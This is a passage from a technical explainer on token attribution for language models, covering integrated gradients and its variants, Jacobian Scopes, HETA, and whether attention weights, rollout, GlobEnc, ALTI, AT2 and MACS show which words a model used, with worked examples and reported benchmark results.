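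The L2 norm of the products is harder to interpret than their sum. A token with products of 5 and −5 gets a score of 7.07, even though the straight-line estimate of the effect of removing it is zero. Since "gradient times input" can refer to either version, a reader needs to know which one produced a heatmap.

### When the gradient is zero

The score $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ is 1 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 0$, so an input of 2 is responsible for all of the output. But a slight change to $x$ at 2 has no effect on the output, so the gradient is 0, and so are the gradient norm and gradient times input. This is called saturation, and it also affects language models. When the probability of a token is already close to one, it hardly responds to small changes in the prompt.

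*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer models, lists saturation and instability as weaknesses of plain gradients. One remedy it describes, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over several copies of the input with random noise added. The average is more stable, but in the example it would still be 0 unless the noise pushed $x$ below 1.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, looks further away. It moves the input from a reference to its real value and collects gradients along the way. Let $x$ now stand for all the embeddings of the prompt together, and $x'$ for the reference. The straight path between them is

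$$x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\,(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

Entry $k$ of token $t$ gets the average gradient along this path, multiplied by the distance the entry has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{tk} = (x_{tk} - x'_{tk}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{tk}}\bigl(x(\alpha)\bigr)\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with a reference of 0, the path is $x(\alpha) = 2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full rise in the output.

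The scores always add up in this way. By the chain rule, the target changes along the path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\bigl(x(\alpha)\bigr) = \sum_{t,k} (x_{tk} - x'_{tk})\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{tk}}\bigl(x(\alpha)\bigr).$$

If we integrate both sides from 0 to 1, the left side becomes $f(x) - f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the right side becomes the sum of all the $\mathrm{IG}_{tk}$. Hence

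$$\sum_t \sum_k \mathrm{IG}_{tk} = f(x) - f(x') .$$

This property is conservation, which papers on integrated gradients call completeness. An isolated kink, such as the one at $x = 1$, doesn't affect the proof.

Conservation also requires each token's score to be the plain sum of its entries, so that the token scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. With a norm they generally don't. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the sum. Its reference is a run with the prompt masked, so a positive score means that a token pushed the model towards the target, and a negative score means that it pushed the model away. The path runs between vectors at an inner layer, which already mix information from several tokens, so each score belongs to a position more than to a word.

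Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. With five equal steps, at $x$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the example gives 0.8 instead of 1. Comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ helps check whether there were enough steps.

### What conservation leaves open

Many other paths from $x'$ to $x$ also conserve the total. For the earlier toy score $a \times b$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the straight path from zero gives each word 3, for a total of 6. If the path raises $a$ first and then $b$, the first word gets 0, because $b$ is still zero while $a$ changes, and the second word gets all 6. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that changing the path preserves the main formal properties of integrated gradients except possibly symmetry, the rule that interchangeable inputs get equal scores.

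Researchers have tried to prove that the straight path is the only reasonable one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. The conditions include conservation and a score of zero for any input the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey think that such results strengthen the case for integrated gradients but do not free it from assumptions, since each proof first restricts the kind of method it considers. The reference $x'$ is also a free choice, and conservation holds even for a bad one.

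### A path without words

The straight path between the zero vector and the embedding of "dog" passes through points that don't correspond to any word in the vocabulary. Integrated gradients also moves every token at once, so at the midpoint the model processes six half-embeddings, a kind of input it wasn't trained on. The gradients at these points still count towards the scores.

Liu and colleagues examined gradients along the integration path in Llama 3.2 1B. In one of their prompts, the plain gradient norm credited the prediction "liberal" mainly to "Columbia". Integrated gradients from a zero reference gave much more credit to the first tokens of the prompt, which obscured "Columbia". When the embeddings were at about 1% of their full size, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the earliest positions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks. At intermediate points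 on the path, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients.

Normalization may contribute to the large gradients near zero. It divides a vector by its size, so a shift of a given length changes the result more for a tiny vector than for a full-sized one. Whatever the cause, checking conservation won't reveal the problem, because the total depends only on the two ends of the path.

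A better reference helps only in part. Masked training includes both masks and real words, but not normally mixtures of the two. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* integrates through such mixtures, from the mask to the real token, yet describes them as states on which the model was trained.

### Three repairs for BERT-style models

Between 2021 and 2024, three papers tried to keep the path closer to real language. All three worked with sentiment classifiers built on BERT and similar models, and used a test called log-odds, which replaces the 20% of words with the highest scores and measures the change in the log-probability of the predicted label. A more negative change is better.

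Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes near actual words:

1. Start at the word's embedding and find its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one neighbour as an anchor. One version of the method takes the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in the next step, and another takes the one with the most entries already in range.
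3. Adjust the anchor so that every entry lies between the word's entry and the reference's. An entry outside this range gets the word's own value, moved a fraction $1/m$ of the way to the reference, where $m$ is the number of points.
4. Add the adjusted point to the path and repeat the search from the anchor.

For example, suppose the word is (2, −1), the reference is (0, 0), the anchor is (1.5, 0.5) and $m = 10$. The anchor's first entry is between 0 and 2, so it stays. The second is outside the range from −1 to 0, so it becomes −0.9. The path therefore goes through (1.5, −0.9). Such a point is near a word but usually isn't one. On DistilBERT and SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227.

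The method beat earlier gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. With DistilBERT on IMDB reviews, its best version improved the score from −0.446 with straight paths to −0.878, but a control that chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary still reached −0.834. Most of the gain there evidently didn't require a careful search for related words. As Sanyal and Ren added points, the route became longer and the gap in conservation grew. They reduced the gap by inserting midpoints between neighbouring points.

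Enguehard (2023) argues in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* that moving all the words together can change the sentence's meaning, even if every point is close to a word. He therefore moves one word at a time from the mask's embedding to its own and leaves the rest of the sentence as it is. After scoring every word this way, he divides all the scores by the same number.

By the proof above, the entries for word $i$ then add up to

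$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked}),$$

which is just its leave-one-out score with a mask as the removal operator. Apart from the common divisor and numerical error, the integration adds nothing to the word's score. For a sentence of 25 words, 26 ordinary runs would give the same ranking, whereas the sequential method with 50 steps needs 1,250 gradient computations. The method therefore misses redundant words, as leave-one-out does. The scores no longer add up across the sentence, as Enguehard points out, only within each word.

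On the log-odds test, the sequential method beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations. Ordinary integrated gradients beat the discretized version in all nine when both used the mask as their reference, instead of the padding Sanyal and Ren had used. Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of the embeddings may matter less than they had thought.

In 2024, Sinha Roy and Kundu combined the straight line with the path through vocabulary words. They place evenly spaced points on the line from a mask reference to the word, find a vocabulary word near each point, and adjust it by the third step above. This keeps the path close to the line. The median gap in conservation was 15 to 31%, compared with 30 to 110% for the earlier discretized method, so the scores could still leave a sizeable part of the total unaccounted for.

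The following log-odds results are for DistilBERT on SST2.

| Study | Integrated gradients | Discretized | Sequential | Uniform discretized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and Ren | −0.950 | −1.259 | – | – |
| Enguehard | −1.96 | −1.69 | −2.02 | – |
| Sinha Roy and Kundu | −0.950 | −1.229 | – | −1.653 |

Sinha Roy and Kundu report the same figure for integrated gradients as Sanyal and Ren, who used padding as the reference. Sinha Roy and Kundu's own method uses a mask, so it may score better because of the reference rather than the path. In Enguehard's experiments, using a mask as the reference was enough to greatly improve ordinary integrated gradients. GPT-style models without a mask token can't use this improvement, and none of the three papers tested such a model.

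### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues, whose experiments are from 2026, dispense with both the path and the reference. Their method, Jacobian Scopes, starts from the final vector $y$ that the model turns into logits. The Jacobian $J_t$ is the matrix of rates at which each entry of $y$ responds to each entry of token $t$'s embedding. Computing all of it would take one backward pass for every entry of $y$. They choose a single direction $v$ instead, which needs only one pass, and define the score as

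$$\lVert v^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2 .$$

The direction determines what the score explains. Semantic Scope uses the target token's row of the unembedding matrix, which makes the score identical to the L2 gradient norm of the target's logit. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, because the length of $y$ controls how sharply peaked the output distribution is. Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small shift of $y$ changes the distribution most. To find it, one takes the leading eigenvector of

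$$F = W^{\mathsf T}\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\mathsf T}\bigr)W,$$

where $W$ is the unembedding matrix and $p$ the vector of next-token probabilities.

The experiments covered six models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The models had two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage (LAMBADA) and the end of an English translation from German (IWSLT2017), with 1,000 passages each. The test replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell.

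A Scope did significantly better than the best other method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients did clearly better in the other, translation with Gemma 3 4B. Most of the Scopes' leads were small. For Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, the average change was −1.32 with Fisher Scope, −1.28 with gradient times input, −1.19 with integrated gradients and −0.26 with random tokens. When the test used padding instead of zero vectors, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations.

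Fisher or Temperature Scope always did best, and neither is given the correct token. Semantic Scope did worse than gradient times input in all four comparisons on Qwen models. The advantage therefore seems to come from explaining the whole distribution rather than from using a gradient norm. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most.

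The comparison favours the Scopes in two ways. It compared the best of three Scopes with the best of two rivals, chosen on the same passages. It also reduced both rivals to L2 norms, which removes their signs, so the results don't show how integrated gradients would have done with plain sums. *GrAInS*, by contrast, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, for both language models and models that also take images.

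Jacobian Scopes still assumes that the slope at the actual prompt predicts well what happens when a token is removed. For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, it would give a score of 0. The method also treats all directions of change alike, although few of them lead towards another word, and it can't distinguish a token that supports the output from one that opposes it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attention sinks can also inflate the scores of early tokens.

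### Adding second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, respond to vanishing gradients by measuring curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 0$, the slope is zero but the second derivative is 2, which shows that the output will change as soon as $x$ moves. The Hessian is the matrix of all such second derivatives. HETA combines it with two other quantities to score token $i$:

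$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$S_i$ is the sensitivity estimated from the Hessian of the target's log-probability. $I_i$ measures how much masking the token changes the next-token distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. $M_i$ is a gate that traces attention from the token to the position of the prediction and accounts for the size of the value vectors. The experiments set both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5.

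To motivate this, Pramanik and colleagues offer an example as a failure of both gradients and integrated gradients. The score is $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, the input is (0, 0) and the reference is (−1, −1). The output is zero all along the path, so every attribution is zero, although an input of (2.1, 0) would give 0.1. But zero is correct for integrated gradients, which divides the difference in output between the two ends of the path, because here there is no difference. The second derivatives at (0, 0) are zero too, as is the second derivative of $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, where only the masking term could show that the input matters.

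The Hessian could in principle also capture interactions between words. For the score $a \times b$, the second derivative with respect to both $a$ and $b$ is 1. But HETA's estimator shifts one token's embedding and measures the change in that same token's gradient, so it misses interactions between different tokens. In this example, it would give zero for both words.

The tests used four models, from Qwen2.5 3B to Llama 3.1 70B. One measure, Soft-NC, perturbs the input according to the scores and records how the output distribution shifts. On this measure, HETA scored 10.3 and the best rival 2.05 with GPT-J 6B on LongRA, a dataset that separates related words with distracting sentences. HETA's advantage was much smaller on a conventional deletion test with the same model and data, where it scored 0.60, a competing method called GiLOT scored 0.59, and integrated gradients scored 0.52.

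Another experiment joined an irrelevant story to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words needed for the answer. The measure scales the total credit to one, then subtracts the credit on the story from the credit on the marked words. HETA scored highest, at 4.25 to 5.10 depending on the model. Because HETA never assigns negative credit, its result can't exceed 1 under this definition, so the published figures must be on some other scale. The ranking may still be right, but the size of the lead is hard to interpret.

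The Hessian seems to improve HETA's results but takes more computing time, and much of the method's performance depends on the gate. On GPT-J, the Soft-NC score averaged over the datasets was 9.78 for the full method, 4.31 for the Hessian and masking terms without the gate, and 2.89 for the Hessian term alone. Replacing second derivatives with squared gradients lowered the score on a deletion test from 0.61 to 0.52 and cut the time for 1,000 examples from 455 to 240 seconds. Because the gate multiplies everything else, a token to which it assigns almost no flow gets almost no credit, even if masking that token changes the output a great deal. HETA therefore relies on attention to identify which tokens could have mattered.

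## Do attention weights show which words the model used?

HETA's gate treats attention as evidence of which tokens could have mattered. This is reasonable because attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so whatever "dog" contributes to "barking" has to pass through it. The weights are also positive and sum to one, like shares of credit, and the model already computes them in every run. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that attention maps combined across layers reflect how a transformer routes information more closely than gradient-based scores do.

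If a head at "from" puts 0.6 of its attention on "dog" and 0.3 on "stop", "dog" may not have supplied 60% of what the head used, for several reasons.

### A large weight can pass on little

A head multiplies each weight by a value vector before it adds anything to the stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the head's output at position $i$ as

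$$y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O ,$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's last matrix. They score each token by the length $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j)\rVert$ instead of the weight alone. If $f$ has length 1 for "dog" and 4 for "stop", the scores are 0.6 and 1.2, so "stop" contributes twice as much as "dog" with half the weight.

This makes a large difference in BERT, which puts a marker at the start of the text and a separator after each passage. On 992 Wikipedia samples, the marker, the separator, full stops and commas all received very large weights but generally contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, so the two largely cancelled, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also tended to have shorter vectors than rare ones, although a word's weight was hardly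 related to its frequency.

These tokens are attention sinks. A head's weights must sum to one, so its attention has to go somewhere. Clark and colleagues had suggested that BERT's heads attend to the separator when the text contains nothing relevant to them, and the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found support this. In GPT-style models, the first token is often a sink too. A heatmap of raw weights may therefore give its strongest colour to a token that contributes almost nothing to the head's output.

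Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the scores on German-to-English translation, where people had marked which German word corresponds to each English one. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 29.8% for raw weights and 25.0% for weighted vectors, measured at the step where the model reads the English word back in to predict the next one. At the step that produces the word, the error rates were 47.7% and 41.4%. A reader can therefore easily mistake a good attention map for the word just read in for an explanation of the word predicted next.

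### A position holds more than its own word

From the second layer on, attention operates on vectors that already mix information from several tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT by computing the gradient of each position's vector with respect to every input token, then dividing each gradient's norm by the sum of the norms for that position. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest share at 30% of positions. So when a head in a late layer puts a weight of 0.6 on the position of "dog", the vector at that position also contains a good deal of information from other tokens.

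The blending isn't complete, though. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would have been under 2%. In the last layer, a learned linear map could also pick out the original token from all the tokens in the same text at 93% of positions. The vector at "dog" remains recognizable as the one for "dog", but a later head may be using the other information in it.

### Different weights, same output

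Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output doesn't always determine its weights. Suppose that a text has four words, A to D, and that value vectors have only two entries. The rows of the matrix are the four value vectors:

$$(0.4,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,0.4)\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\\0&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix} = (1,\,1) = (0.1,\,0.4,\,0.4,\,0.1)\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\\0&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first set of weights favours A and D, and the second favours B and C, but the rest of the model receives the same vector in both cases. The two sets differ by a multiple of (1, −1, −1, 1). Multiplying this list by the matrix gives zero, and its entries sum to zero, so adding a small multiple of it to the weights changes neither the output nor the sum of the weights.

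With $n$ tokens and value vectors of $d$ entries, there are at least $n-d-1$ independent directions of this kind. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions usually gives another valid set of weights. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions.

To deal with this, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that the matrix turns into zero and call the rest effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights become (0, ⅙, ⅙, ⅓). In BERT, the subtraction removed the peak of attention on the separator in the middle layers. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) avoids this by using a different projection that yields a probability distribution. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*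 (2021) objects that the proof considers only how a head uses its weights, and shows that the size of the key vectors used to compute those weights also matters.

The proof is weaker evidence against attention than it may seem. The model computed one particular set of weights, and removing a word would have a different effect under each of the two sets in the example. If we set D's value vector to zero and keep the weights fixed, each entry of the output falls by 0.8 with the first set and by 0.2 with the second. Effective attention gives D the same score in both cases, so it discards a difference that leave-one-out would detect.

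### "Attention is not explanation", and the reply

The best-known dispute about attention concerns networks older than the transformer. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, and the prediction depends on that average.

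Jain and Wallace first asked whether attention weights rank words in the same order as gradients and leave-one-out do. On IMDB film reviews, Kendall's rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On posts about hockey or baseball, both correlations were at most 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out usually agreed with each other much more closely. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on IMDB rose to about 0.65, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from context mixing.

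They then asked whether different weights would have led to a different prediction. They shuffled the weights while keeping the rest of the trained model fixed, and the output often hardly changed. For each text, they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would move the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and they often found them. For one negative review, the model's attention was on "waste", but moving it to "was" gave essentially the same output. Jain and Wallace conclude that one can't say the model made its prediction because it attended to particular words. An exception was recognizing diabetes in hospital records, where a few telling words seem to decide the positive cases, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

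Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but not their argument from substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had treated the weights separately from the parts of the model that compute them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also say that attention may offer one explanation among several. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and a classifier that reduces them to a single number can reach that number with many different weightings.

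They ran four tests on the same kind of BiLSTM. One test made all the attention weights equal. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention can't explain much there. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Another test retrained the model from different random starting points. The weights for negative diabetes cases varied widely even without an adversary, which makes the substitute weights found for those cases less impressive.

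In a third test, they trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though it was harder than finding substitute weights for one text at a time. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original's, and its attention weights diverged from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69.

The last test gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes words separately, and measured how well the network did the original task.

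| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST film reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a BiLSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's own weights pick out words that are useful for the task. But a word can be useful to the simple network even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it, so this is stronger evidence that the weights are meaningful than that they are faithful. The adversarial models probably did well on their own because a BiLSTM can carry information about "waste" to the position of "was", which the simple network can't do.

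The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and say this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. They defend attention as a plausible explanation and as a sign that the model learned something about which words matter. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words would choose attention over methods designed for that purpose. One reason is that attention weights are fast to obtain, and most later methods try to keep that speed while correcting the weights.

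### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, traces attention back to the input words. In each layer, it averages the weights over all heads to get a matrix $A^{(\ell)}$. Since the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward, it mixes in the identity matrix $I$, then multiplies the layers together:

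$$\hat A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac12 A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)} .$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ adds up every path from word $j$ to position $i$, with each path counting for the product of its weights.

Take a two-layer model and only the words "stop", "dog" and "from". Suppose the average weights in the first layer are (1, 0, 0) at "stop", (0.6, 0.4, 0) at "dog" and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) at "from". In the second layer, "from" has the weights (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Mixing in the identity gives

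$$\hat A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&0.7&0\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^{(2)}_{\text{from}} = (0.05,\ 0.35,\ 0.6).$$

The rollout scores at "from" are then

$$0.05\,(1,0,0) + 0.35\,(0.3,0.7,0) + 0.6\,(0.1,0.3,0.6) = (0.215,\ 0.425,\ 0.36).$$

"Stop" had a weight of only 0.1 in the second layer but gets 0.215, almost half of it through "dog". "Dog" falls from 0.7 to 0.425.

Abnar and Zuidema compared raw attention with rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In the last layer, the rank correlation with the effect of replacing single words was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On film reviews with DistilBERT, however, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

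One weakness of rollout is that it always assigns half the weight to the residual stream, whose real share varies. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also points out that rollout ignores the value vectors and the MLPs. Rollout doesn't depend on the target either, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* notes for image classes, so "barking" and "crying" would get the same heatmap. For such reasons, *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's vectors change.

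Abnar and Zuidema warn that in GPT-style models, rollout will favour early tokens, because later positions can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. The first position can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. If twelve layers all had the matrix $\hat A^{(1)}$ above, "stop" would get 96% of the credit at "from", even though "from" puts three times as much attention on "dog" in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema suggest correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

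### Measuring the contributions themselves

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, keep rollout's multiplication but replace the weights with the sizes of actual contributions. Within one layer, token $j$ contributes to position $i$ the vector

$$z_{i\leftarrow j} = g_i\Bigl(\sum_h a^h_{ij} f^h(x_j) + [i=j]\,x_i\Bigr).$$

The sum runs over the heads, and the last term adds the residual stream when $i=j$. The function $g_i$ is the normalization step with its divisor held fixed, so that it can act on each contribution separately. GlobEnc applies the layer's second normalization in the same way and takes the length of the result. It leaves out the direct effect of the MLP, which is nonlinear and so can't be split this way.

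The paper compares the scores with gradient times input for a BERT model that classifies film reviews. The rank correlation was −0.24 for ordinary rollout, 0.44 for rollout with weighted value vectors, 0.73 once the residual stream was included at its real size, and 0.77 for GlobEnc. Including the first normalization without the second gave −0.21, so adding another part of the model to the calculation can make the scores much worse. The comparison measures only agreement with another attribution method, which may itself be wrong.

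A contribution's length ignores its direction. Suppose three tokens contribute (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) to a position. The sum is (4, 0), because the last two cancel, but by length they get 60% of the credit. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, propose, scores a contribution $t_{ij}$ by how close it is to the output $y_i$ of the attention block:

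$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij}\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ik}\rVert_1\bigr)} .$$

The L1 norm keeps a few unusually large entries from dominating. In the example, the first token gets all the credit and the other two get none. These scores describe the sum well, but removing just one of the other two tokens would change the output, so a score of zero doesn't mean that a token has no effect. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of $c_{ij}$ across layers, as rollout does.

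In the main test, Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens, up to half of the text, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall is better. These results are for BERT:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 |
| Integrated gradients (L2 norm) | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 |
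| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 |

ALTI also gave more consistent scores across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. But it stops before the classifier, so like rollout it can't explain why the model chose one class over another. It also leaves out the MLPs. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes them with Value Zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes at each position.

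All these scores treat the attention weights as fixed, so a word that only directs attention to another word gets no credit. Other methods therefore split the credit between the weights and the values.

### Learning which heads to count

AT2, the method that learns from random removals how much to count each head, doesn't try to work out what each attention weight ought to mean. If $\theta$ is a head's learned coefficient, the scoring rule in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) amounts, for a single output token, to

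$$s_j = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a^{(\ell,h)}_j ,$$

where $a^{(\ell,h)}_j$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$. Fitting the coefficients takes removals on many training examples, but a new response needs none.

The paper reports that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that remove tokens afresh for each response, and takes several times less computation. This held whether the response was credited to the supplied text or to the model's own intermediate reasoning. Averaging the attention over heads and layers was often quite inaccurate. Using AT2's scores to cut unimportant text from the prompt improved the answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages.

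This is good evidence that attention contains usable information about the effects of removal, if one knows which heads to count. A single coefficient per head can discount a head whose attention mostly goes to sinks, but it can't correct a head that gives large weights to two tokens when one has a short value vector and the other a long one.

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes MACS, a score that requires no training. For each prompt token, MACS takes the largest weight that any head in a layer gives it from the position where the model is predicting. (Attention to the model's earlier output is first spread evenly over the prompt.) It multiplies this weight by 0.8, adds 0.2 so that a weight of zero in one layer can't reduce the whole score to zero, and multiplies the results across layers. For the same average weight, a token scores higher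 when its weights are steady across layers. Largest weights of 0.5 in each of three layers give 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22, while weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.92 × 0.44 × 0.44 ≈ 0.18.

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and 350 questions whose answers appear in an accompanying text. The area under the precision–recall curve measures how well a method ranks the answer's tokens above the rest, and a perfect score is 1. A second measure compares how much the model's output changes when attention to the highest-scoring tokens is blocked with how much it changes when attention to the lowest-scoring tokens is blocked. AttnLRP, the strongest competing method, passes shares of the output score backwards through the model.

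| Method | Finding the answer | Effect of blocking (higher is better) | Tokens generated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 | – |
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 3.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 3.49 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 | 5.69 |

The speeds come from a separate test on summaries, in which the model alone generated 7.46 tokens per second. Rollout ran out of memory on some of the longer texts, so its figure covers only the texts it completed.

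When testing how well each method finds the answer, Lan and colleagues use its score at its best moment during the response, which they can identify only because they know where the answer is. Someone using MACS on a new question wouldn't know which moment to look at, so 0.601 overstates how well it would do in ordinary use. The blocking test averages the scores over the whole response, so it doesn't have this problem. MACS and AttnLRP did about equally well on that test.

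### When the weights are informative

Raw attention weights give a direct answer to questions about a single head, such as which position it reads from. They become less reliable as evidence about words with each layer that mixes information across positions, and so does rollout in deep GPT-style models.

Attention weights are the best guide to which words the model used when it has to find something in the prompt and copy or translate it. In almost 98% of cases in the MACS experiment, the scores pointed to the answer most clearly before the model began to write it, which suggests the model located the answer first. The translation results also fit this pattern if the weights are scaled by the value vectors and matched to the right step.

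Attention weights are least informative when the model barely relies on them. Equal weights did nearly as well as learned ones on Wiegreffe and Pinter's news articles, and You and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that ignored the text. Before interpreting an attention heatmap, it is therefore worth removing a few of the highlighted words to see whether the output changes.

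## Should credit go to the word that is read or to the words that direct the reading?

In an example from *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a passage mentions the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. Both names are candidate answers, and the phrase "the author of the play" determines which one the model should use. An attention head that copies "Shakespeare" into the answer reads the name, but the phrase may be why it reads that name instead of "Walton".

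The name supplies a value vector to the head, while the phrase helps shape the queries and keys that set the attention weight. The head multiplies the weight by the value, so its output depends on both. Layer-wise relevance propagation has a separate rule for each kind of step in the model, so anyone applying it to a transformer has to decide how to divide credit for this product between the weight and the value.

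### Passing relevance back through the layers

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP starts from the target score, such as the logit of "barking", and works backwards. At each step, it divides the relevance of every output number among the input numbers that produced it. A token's score is the sum of the relevance that reaches the entries of its embedding. LRP requires conservation in every layer, meaning that the total relevance should stay the same at each step.

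Most of a transformer's parameters are in linear layers, which compute $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$. Here each input gets relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

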